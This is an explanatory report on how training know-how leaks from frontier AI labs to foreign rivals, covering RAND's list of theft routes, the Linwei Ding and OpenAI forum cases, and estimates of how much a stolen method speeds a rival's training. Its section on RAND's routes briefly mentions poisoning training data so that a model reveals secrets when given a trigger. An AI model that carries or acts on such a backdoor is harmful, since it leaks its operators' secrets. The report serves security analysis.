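# Theft of training know-how from frontier AI labs and its effect on the pace of foreign training runs

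## What a frontier training run needs and what can be stolen

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A foreign rival could steal a lab's finished model or its training know-how, which is everything the lab knows about how to train a model, including its methods, settings, engineering practice and long record of what did not work. A rival can use a stolen model immediately, but if it steals only know-how, it still has to train its own model on its own chips. How much the know-how speeds up that training depends on exactly what the rival obtains and what it already has.

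### From data to weights

A training run is a computation that turns data and code into a model, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Staff first gather text, program code, images and other material, filter it and remove duplicates. Engineers write the training code, which fixes the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and many settings, such as how much to adjust the model at each step. The model starts as billions or trillions of random numbers, called weights. The code feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this through trillions of words.

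This stage, pretraining, yields a model that can continue a text but follows requests poorly. The lab then trains it further in post-training, using worked examples and feedback about which of its answers were good. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

Researchers measure the size of a run in operations, single steps of arithmetic, and they use the word "compute" for the total. To price a run, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, use a simple formula:

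cost = operations needed ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. For pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of roughly 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Know-how can lower that cost through better methods, which reduce the number of operations needed, and through better engineering, which raises utilisation.

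### Many experiments, one final run

The formula covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that, a lab does many smaller training runs to find out which ideas hold up at scale ("derisking runs", a phrase Epoch AI quotes), generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases.

These preparations cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs took 9.6 per cent of it. They could make the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. These shares are rough because they measure spending rather than operations, and experiments tend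 to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. MiniMax's share also depends on a guess about a single model, Hailuo 02, and drops to about 12 per cent without the Hailuo models. Even so, final runs account for the smaller part of compute spending at all three companies.

The compute used in a final training run can fall even as the total used to develop the model rises. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute*, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, since OpenAI's projected research spending on compute had risen to about $9 billion for 2025. The $5.6 million that the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported for its V3 model caused some confusion in early 2025 because it covered only the final run. DeepSeek itself said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's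 spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

This matters for theft because, if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor who already knows can reach the same result for a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu draw this conclusion and look for evidence of it in their data. Companies behind the frontier should be able to skip experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not, and with only three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive. It is fairly well established that labs spend heavily on finding out what works, but it is unclear how much of that spending a follower avoids.

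### What a thief can take

Weights are the most obvious target, because they are a file. Another is the cleaned training data, including material that a lab has bought or generated with its own models. The remaining targets are knowledge rather than products, and they are harder to define.

Algorithmic insights are the part that has received the most careful definition. The term comes from RAND, an American research organisation, where Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define them as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make a material difference to how efficient, capable or deployable an AI system is. The definition takes in both the idea and its working implementation. It leaves out weights, raw datasets and compute, and also general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary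 implementation. (A method for cleaning data counts as an insight. The cleaned data does not.) Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights into three classes:

- Pretraining and training-time insights change what a lab trains or how it trains it. An example is the finding, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022 under the name Chinchilla, that many labs had been building models too large for the amount of data they used. With the same compute, a smaller model and more data gave a better result.
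- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding a small model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks them, which takes less time than writing them.

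The last class has some relevance to training. Reinforcement learning requires the model to produce enormous numbers of answers during the run, so a trick that speeds up answering can also speed up training.

All of these examples are public. The insights a rival would want to steal now are still secret, so no such list can include them, and outsiders can only guess how many there are and how much they matter.

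Engineering know-how is the practical knowledge that keeps thousands of chips working together on one training run: how to divide a model among them, how to notice when a chip has failed, and how to restart without losing days of work. It overlaps with RAND's definition, which covers techniques for distributed training, but much of it is habit and experience that nobody would call novel. Records of failed attempts are also useful, even when they contain no invention. For example, a log might show that a promising change stops helping above a certain model size. Anyone who reads it can skip that experiment, and most of the money goes to experiments.

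A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so they can leave the lab in many ways.

### One model, or every later model

A thief who steals a weight file has a working model on the first day and can run it, adapt it and sell access to it without any research of its own. But the file is only one model, and it becomes outdated as newer ones appear. Know-how has what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because a rival can adapt a better training method to its own machines and apply it to each model it builds from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that had obtained the core techniques before researchers described them publicly in 2017 could have made every language model it was able to train far more usable.

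Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more bluntly in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that stealing the weights of GPT-4 without the recipe would do little for China. He expected this to change once a model could carry out AI research, because its weights could then be used to produce new methods, and he regarded the theft of such a model as the worst case. The distinction between weights and know-how is therefore clearest for models that cannot do AI research. Even then, someone who studies the weights can work out some of the methods used to train the model.

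Some stolen innovations give an edge for weeks and others perhaps for years. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a technique's value to a thief depends partly on its transferability (whether it works on other kinds of model and other hardware) and its shelf life (how long it takes for something better to replace it or for others to discover it).

A stolen training recipe is of little use to an organisation without the chips, data and engineers needed to use it. Such an organisation might sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to close one gap in its own knowledge, but it will not build a frontier model. This is the main reason the same leak could have a large effect in one country and almost none in another.

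### Effective compute

Two terms make it possible to compare methods with chips. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a method cuts the computation needed for a given result. If a new method reaches the old result with half the operations, its multiplier is two, and adopting it helps a lab as much as doubling its chips would. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, so it rises when a lab buys more hardware or learns more efficient methods.

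Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. Over roughly the same period, the physical compute used in frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year. Combined, the two gains increased effective compute more than tenfold a year.

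The threefold figure is an average over the whole field, and much of the progress behind it was published and available to rivals without theft, so it doesn't measure how much a stolen secret would help them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they do not try to quantify the effect of any theft; their study draws on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts about how insights leak and how to protect them. Aschenbrenner does give a number in *Situational Awareness*, where he says the leading labs' secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger, but this is a forecast he made while arguing for much tighter security.

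### Theft and other ways of learning

Every lab has lawfully learned most of what it knows from others. Theft here means acquiring or passing on know-how without the owner's authorisation. This includes cases where an employee who is allowed to see a method gives it to an outsider.

Some training know-how is already public. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone may use the description. Hiring is harder to classify. An engineer who changes employers can lawfully bring skill and judgement, but generally not files or specific secrets. Companies fight over this boundary in court. OpenAI and Apple, for example, have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Distillation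 means training one model on the outputs of another, which requires no access to the other model's code, data or experiment logs. Labs routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

Denain and Wu also mention that a competitor may simply learn that something is possible and concentrate its efforts there, which no security measure can prevent.

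### Why the debate is mostly about China

China has the large AI companies, experienced engineers and many chips that it would need to use stolen know-how. US export controls limit its access to the best chips, and a shortage of chips makes efficient methods more valuable. Its labs are also close behind American ones. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI judged the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models to have "effectively closed". The small gap doesn't prove theft, because a country with good engineers can close one by itself.

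In April 2026 the White House accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. On 8 September the US cyber defence agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies, and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Both accusations are about distillation, and neither is a finding that these companies hold an American lab's training code or records.

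Beijing rejects these allegations. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance in science and technology, and the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). When a press report in October alleged Chinese spying on Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, another foreign ministry spokesman called it "groundless speculation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

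Not all the suspects come from China. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a Russian whom US authorities charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir. Prosecutors have also charged a Saudi employee of OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record conversations through a device behind a conference-room television. His attorney told reporters that the alleged conduct was out of character and noted that the charge falls under a federal recording statute. Prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

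## How know-how leaves a lab: routes and known cases

Training know-how is easier to steal than a frontier model's weights, which an attacker has to move out of a guarded data centre as a very large file. The most valuable parts of that know-how can be short, hundreds of employees may know them, and anyone who understands a method can pass it on by describing it aloud.

### Why know-how is easier to take than weights

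*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) compares how much data a thief would have to move to steal a lab's know-how and to steal its weights. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about a race between an American and a Chinese AI company. Dean imagines ranking everything a lab has learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping only the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, which is three or four pages. He defines a lab's defences as failing if a thief gets more than one kilobyte of that, roughly 150 to 200 words. Stealing a frontier model's weights would mean moving about 2 terabytes a month. Dean describes stealing the know-how as a task around a million times smaller, but his figures give a ratio of about two billion.

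The kilobyte figure is an assumption. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of their advantage would fit on half a page, and some of it clearly would not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose RAND study supplied the definition of algorithmic insights, point out that insights range from a trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Long insights are harder to steal because nobody can memorise them, but short ones aren't necessarily less valuable. The transformer is a compact idea, and participants in RAND's workshop thought an insight of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

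Fewer people and machines also need access to weights than to training methods. RAND's earlier study of weight security set out five levels of protection, and at the second a lab already keeps weights on servers and off laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft. A lab can't do the same with its methods, because engineers need them to do their jobs. A thief needs only one copy of a training recipe, which may be in code, documents or people's memories, and each of these needs a different defence.

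Some insights become visible when a lab releases a product. Competitors could see that a model was reasoning at length before it answered, for example, and could start work on the same idea. Other insights, such as a subtle change to the training procedure, leave no visible trace in the finished model, so a rival would need a source inside the lab to learn them.

### How many insiders might be leaking

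Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to its methods in 2024 and could probably reproduce them from memory. He expects that number to reach about 2,000 in 2026. He also assumes that 0.5 per cent of the people with access were leaking to a foreign rival in 2024, as spies or under coercion, and that the share peaks at 1 per cent in 2026. That would be about five people in 2024 and about 20 in 2026.

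Dean bases the 0.5 per cent on the Manhattan Project, where he says spies made up roughly that share of the 1,000 most important staff. This basis is thin because it is a single wartime weapons project, the share counts only spies who were eventually identified, and the project differed from a modern software company in how it hired and who wanted its secrets. He also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, which gave some support to the idea that even a group of 200 closely watched employees could include a spy or someone acting under coercion. He describes many of his predictions as highly uncertain and invites others to dispute them.

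The conclusion is less sensitive to the exact rate than one might expect. If each of 1,000 people has the same small, independent probability *p* of leaking, then

chance of at least one leaker = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

At Dean's rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one leaker is above 99 per cent. At a tenth of that rate, it is about 39 per cent. One leaker may be enough if the secret is short, but that person may not know the most useful parts or be able to tell which parts a rival is missing. The calculation does not show whether any particular lab has such a person.

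### RAND's 44 routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked which routes a thief could use and what kind of attacker could manage each. They kept 38 routes from the list in RAND's earlier study of weights and added six that matter mainly because people can see insights or talk about them. The 44 routes fall into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Software flaws that let an attacker run programs on a lab's machines |
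| Compromising credentials | 3 | Deceiving staff into granting access, or using exposed passwords and keys |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Weaknesses in the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Badly configured systems and poorly protected extra copies |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, leaks through coding assistants, poisoned training data |
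| Human sources | 7 | Bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, former employees, leading conversations |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Surveillance, eavesdropping and attacks on connected devices |
| Physical access | 9 | Anything from a glance at someone's screen to an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 4 | Suppliers, outside software and front companies |

A category with more routes isn't necessarily more dangerous, and a real operation would usually combine several routes. An attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to read internal messages, and learn from them whom to approach next.

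Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They judged whether each route was feasible for five grades of attacker. The weakest is one person with some security expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each about the reasons for their ratings.

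The workshop participants worried most about human sources, including spies and employees who accidentally reveal something in a conference talk or a conversation with a friend. AI researchers work in a culture that values openness, so a stranger who asks detailed technical questions may look like an interested colleague. Remote work makes it harder to check informally whether a request is genuine. RAND lists former employees as a separate route because they take what they remember with them.

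The experts also thought that even the weakest attacker could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered outside software. These routes work mostly because of the lab's own mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes submitted to the hosting site GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password. An attacker who finds a working password doesn't need to buy a previously unknown software flaw, which can sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million.

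Insiders are in the third of the five grades, along with organised criminal groups. An individual employee has far less money and expertise than such a group, but already has access that the group would have to work to obtain.

AI tools have added new routes. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase might show employees material from projects they have no permission to see. An attacker might also poison training data so that a model later reveals secrets when given the right trigger. Security staff at frontier labs told the researchers that they were increasingly concerned about both.

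These ratings are judgements about what attackers could do and don't measure how often anyone has done it. The choice of participants may have influenced them. Three of the 20 specialised in attacks through human sources and only one in AI research, so the group knew more about how secrets escape than about which secrets would help a rival. Some of the cybersecurity specialists doubted that costly protection against physical surveillance was worthwhile, whereas most of those from intelligence work considered it essential against a state. But the two groups overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of insiders and human sources.

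### Linwei Ding and Google

There are few public cases, and none has established that a foreign government directed a theft of training know-how from an American lab or that such a theft improved a rival's training run. The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and took files about the computing systems the company uses to train its models.

Ding began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, and the original indictment dates the last upload to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Around June 2022 he was discussing a post as chief technology officer with Rongshu, a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and acting as its chief executive while still working for Google. In November 2023 he circulated a document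 that mentioned Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. According to the indictment, Google first noticed suspicious uploads that same month, about a year and a half after they began.

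He took mostly engineering know-how. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units) and of its systems built on graphics chips. It also lists the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a network card designed by Google. A company building a training cluster would want to know these things, but they don't include a model's weights or a recipe for training one.

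The reported amounts vary. The Justice Department cites more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports that prosecutors alleged more than 1,200 documents totaling over 14,000 pages. The smaller figure may cover only the material that prosecutors treated as secret, since Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets. Either amount was too much to memorize, and the copying left records that investigators could later find.

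Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14. Economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions because he found enough evidence for them.

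There was some evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Ding had cited China's national AI policies to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The Justice Department also said that he meant to assist two entities controlled by the Chinese government. But the espionage counts depended on what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he took the files, and he applied to the talent programme months later. The Justice Department is appealing against the judge's decision. If it wins, the courts will have accepted that Ding meant to benefit China's government, but that would not show that the government recruited or directed him.

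On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

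It is much less clear whether anyone else gained from the files. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury in his closing argument that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The conviction for theft doesn't settle the question, because a person can steal a trade secret without using it.

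On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities, and said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of American trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of the other four was MiraclePlus, a programme that supports new companies, which the State Department said had given Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied having invested and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

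The sanctions are an official accusation, not a court's finding. Because the State Department's wording uses "or", it could apply to a company that took part in a theft without benefiting from it. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, which is the area that Google's files covered, but no public evidence connects those files to a model that Zhisuan or any other Chinese company has trained.

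Ding was also unusually careless. He sought investors and advertised Google's technology, according to Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, who told The Wire China that other cases have shown similar but less blatant behaviour. Someone passing secrets quietly to a single buyer would have no reason to do either, so the cases that reach court may not be typical of most theft.

### The breach of OpenAI's internal forum

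A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing people familiar with it. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. So the only public judgement about who was responsible is OpenAI's own.

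Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach and argued that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He worried about what a more capable attacker could do by the same route. Labs find the know-how in forum posts hard to protect because the posts are short, written in plain language for colleagues, and useful only if many people can read them. It is not publicly known which discussions the hacker read or whether a competitor ever saw the material, so it is impossible to estimate how much the breach helped anyone.

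### Disputes between American companies

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before he was due to start at OpenAI. Like the claims in the litigation between OpenAI and Apple, this was an accusation in a civil suit, and it involved no foreign government. But departing employees are one of the routes that RAND's experts thought feasible for every grade of attacker. A foreign company that hires from an American lab could receive know-how in the same way, whether or not it asked for it.

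A domestic dispute is easier to pursue in one respect, because the same courts have jurisdiction over both companies. They can order a new employer to hand over records and bar an engineer from certain work. A lab that suspected a competitor in China would find it much harder to learn what had happened to its files.

### Jacob Coxon's claim about spies

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David on a podcast that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. This claim goes much further than the public cases. When Bet-David asked how sure he was, Coxon said "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September and had since warned publicly that AI development was moving dangerously fast.

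Coxon supported the claim by arguing that the labs' hiring gives spies an opportunity. He said the labs recruit quickly from around the world and vet new employees far less strictly than defence contractors do. He wants mandatory background checks and possibly limits on hiring like those in the aerospace industry. He has worked at both companies and can describe from experience how they hire and what a researcher can see. His account of weak vetting therefore carries some weight, but it isn't evidence that a spy has exploited that weakness. In NDTV's report he identifies no spy and describes no incident.

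Coxon's figure is modest compared with Dean's forecast. If 1,000 people at a lab have access to its methods, a 90 per cent chance of at least one spy requires only about one spy for every 430 people, less than half the rate that Dean assumed for 2024. The comparison doesn't make either number reliable, because Dean extrapolated from the 1940s and Coxon gave a personal estimate in an interview. Even if Coxon is right, a spy might see only a small part of a lab's work, and a Chinese lab would still have to receive that part, understand it and make it work on its own chips.

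## How a stolen method changes what a rival's chips can achieve

Suppose a rival has obtained a secret training method, understood it and made it work. How much it gains depends on the method's compute multiplier:

effective compute = *m* × *C*

Here *C* is physical compute and *m* is the multiplier, measured against the methods the rival used before.

### A cheaper run or a stronger model

The rival can use *C*/*m* operations to train the model it had already planned, or keep the run at its planned size and get a model that would have taken *m* × *C* operations with its old methods. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrated this in a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek. In his example, a multiplier of two lets a lab score 40 per cent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 per cent for $50 million instead of $100 million.

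The $22 million run of 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example would take about 47 days on 10,000 H800 chips. A method with a multiplier of three would cut that to 16 days and $7.5 million. If the rival used its chips for the full 47 days instead, it would get a model that would have taken about 140 days without the method.

A better training method can let a lab match a larger model with less compute or surpass it with the same compute. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's outputs, allows only the first.

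A multiplier also has to be compared with the gap in chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and steals a method with a multiplier of three, its disadvantage shrinks from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, which still leaves it well behind.

### Turning a multiplier into time

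People usually want to know how many months a theft is worth. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it has grown by *g* to the power *t*. Setting this equal to *m* and solving for *t* gives

years gained = ln(*m*) ÷ ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The answer depends heavily on what *g* includes. If methods alone improve threefold a year, a multiplier of three is worth exactly 12 months. But if physical compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the same multiplier is worth only about five months.

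Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The field would normally take 12 months to find an equal improvement in methods. With the stolen method, the rival reaches a given level of capability five months sooner if its supply of chips is growing as fast as the leaders' has. For a rival that cannot get more chips, the gain is closer to 12 months, because it can advance only through better methods. Export controls therefore increase the time a Chinese lab gains from a stolen method, even though they also leave it with fewer chips to use the method on.

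Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows spending growing somewhat more slowly at the two leading companies, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, although these figures cover all their compute and not just training. Using them instead of fivefold would change the five months to between five and six.

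Estimates of how fast methods improve vary far more. The threefold figure comes from the study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls.

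| Yearly improvement in methods | Source of the figure | Time gained from *m* = 3, methods only | Time gained if compute also grows 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of Ho's range | 19 months | 6 months |
| 3x | Study cited by RAND | 12 months | 5 months |
| 4x | Amodei | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 6 months | 3 months |
| 60x | MIRI | 3 months | 2 months |

A given multiplier saves a rival less time when the field moves faster, because the rival would have found an equal improvement sooner anyway. But a leader that is improving quickly also builds up more secrets each month. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumed that methods improve roughly threefold a year and estimated that the leaders' secrets were worth as much as a cluster at least ten times larger. By the formula, a tenfold multiplier is worth about 25 months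 of progress in methods, or ten months of total progress. He also compared theft with export controls, which he thought might triple the cost of compute for Chinese labs. A stolen multiplier of three would cancel that increase.

These conversions probably overstate what a rival gains from a stolen method. Ho thinks much of what researchers measure as better algorithms is really better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. If so, a rival that steals a method without the data would gain less than the table shows.

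### The experiments a thief need not run

A rival that knows which method works also avoids the cost of finding out. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took between about a tenth and a quarter of research spending on compute, leaving a much larger share from which a rival could save.

A rival with $200 million to spend on research compute might plan to use $25 million on a final run and $175 million on everything else. If it then steals a method with a multiplier of three, along with records that let it skip some of its experiments, it can move the money it saves into the final run.

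| Share of other spending avoided | Money for the final run | Increase in physical compute | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | 1x | 3x |
| 10 per cent | $42.5 million | 1.7x | 5.1x |
| 25 per cent | $68.75 million | 2.75x | 8.25x |
| 50 per cent | $112.5 million | 4.5x | 13.5x |

In this example, avoiding a quarter of the other spending helps the rival almost as much as the stolen method. The benefit could be slightly larger than the table shows, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so a dollar moved from experiments to the final run buys more operations. The rival could instead leave the final run unchanged and start it earlier.

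The gain may be smaller than this. The $175 million also pays for generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases, and a thief may still need to do both. The thief may also have to retest a stolen method on different chips. A run several times larger also needs more training data and engineers who can keep it going.

Records of failure are especially useful because small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab learns which ones fail only by paying for larger tests.

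*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman, 2026) cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on research compute since 2024. If final runs took a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, about $16 billion went to other work. A follower could not avoid all of the equivalent spending, but even a small share of it would exceed the entire research budget of MiniMax or Z.ai.

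Nobody has measured how much a thief would save, and the closest evidence comes from companies and academics who copied advances without stealing records. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. DeepSeek's version, R1, may have used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Epoch AI, which reports these cases, also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from the frontier has not freed them from experimenting. A rival with an American lab's failure logs might do better than they have, but this is an inference from how labs work, not an observation.

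### Why several stolen methods are worth less than their product

A thief who takes five methods, each with a multiplier of 1.5, will probably gain less than the factor of 7.6 that comes from multiplying them together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested well-known improvements in language models by changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute the model needed to reach the same error. When they combined the improvements, the system was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that the transformer replaced, while multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times.

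At threefold progress a year, a factor of 21.7 equals about 34 months of progress and a factor of 7.9 equals about 23. Simple multiplication would therefore add almost a year to the estimate.

Training methods often solve the same problem, so their benefits overlap. If two techniques both make training more stable, whichever one the lab adopts first removes most of the instability and leaves little for the other to fix. A technique that gave an American lab a multiplier of two might therefore give almost nothing to a Chinese lab that had already solved the same problem in its own way.

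Gundlach and colleagues used very small models, with at most 29 million weights, so their exact ratio may not hold in a frontier run. Some multipliers also change with the size of the run. But overlap is likely at any size, so adding up the best published result for each stolen method will usually exaggerate what a theft is worth.

### A single theft or a standing leak

The discussion so far has assumed a single theft. But a rival with a source who stays inside the lab, or with lasting access to its internal messages, keeps receiving new methods as the lab develops them.

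Suppose a leader and a rival have equal chips, and that each year the leader's methods become three times as efficient while the rival's own research makes its methods twice as efficient. A single theft brings the rival level with the leader, but the leader is 1.5 times as efficient (3 ÷ 2) after one year and 2.25 times as efficient after two. If a continuing leak instead always gives the rival the methods the leader had six months earlier, the leader stays about 1.7 times as efficient (the square root of three) for as long as the leak lasts.

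| Time since the theft or the start of the leak's effect | Gap after a single theft | Gap with a standing leak |
|---|---|---|
| At once | none | 1.7x |
| 1 year | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 2 years | 2.25x | 1.7x |
| 3 years | 3.4x | 1.7x |

For about the first 16 months, the single complete theft helps the rival more. After that, the leak helps more, and its advantage keeps growing. A security breach that the lab discovers and closes may therefore do less lasting harm than one employee who leaks unnoticed, even if the breach exposes far more at the time.

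The assumed rates are illustrative. The two companies' rates of progress also aren't independent, because American labs read Chinese papers and can study models whose weights Chinese companies publish. If the leak covers only some of the leader's methods, the gap in the others will keep widening.

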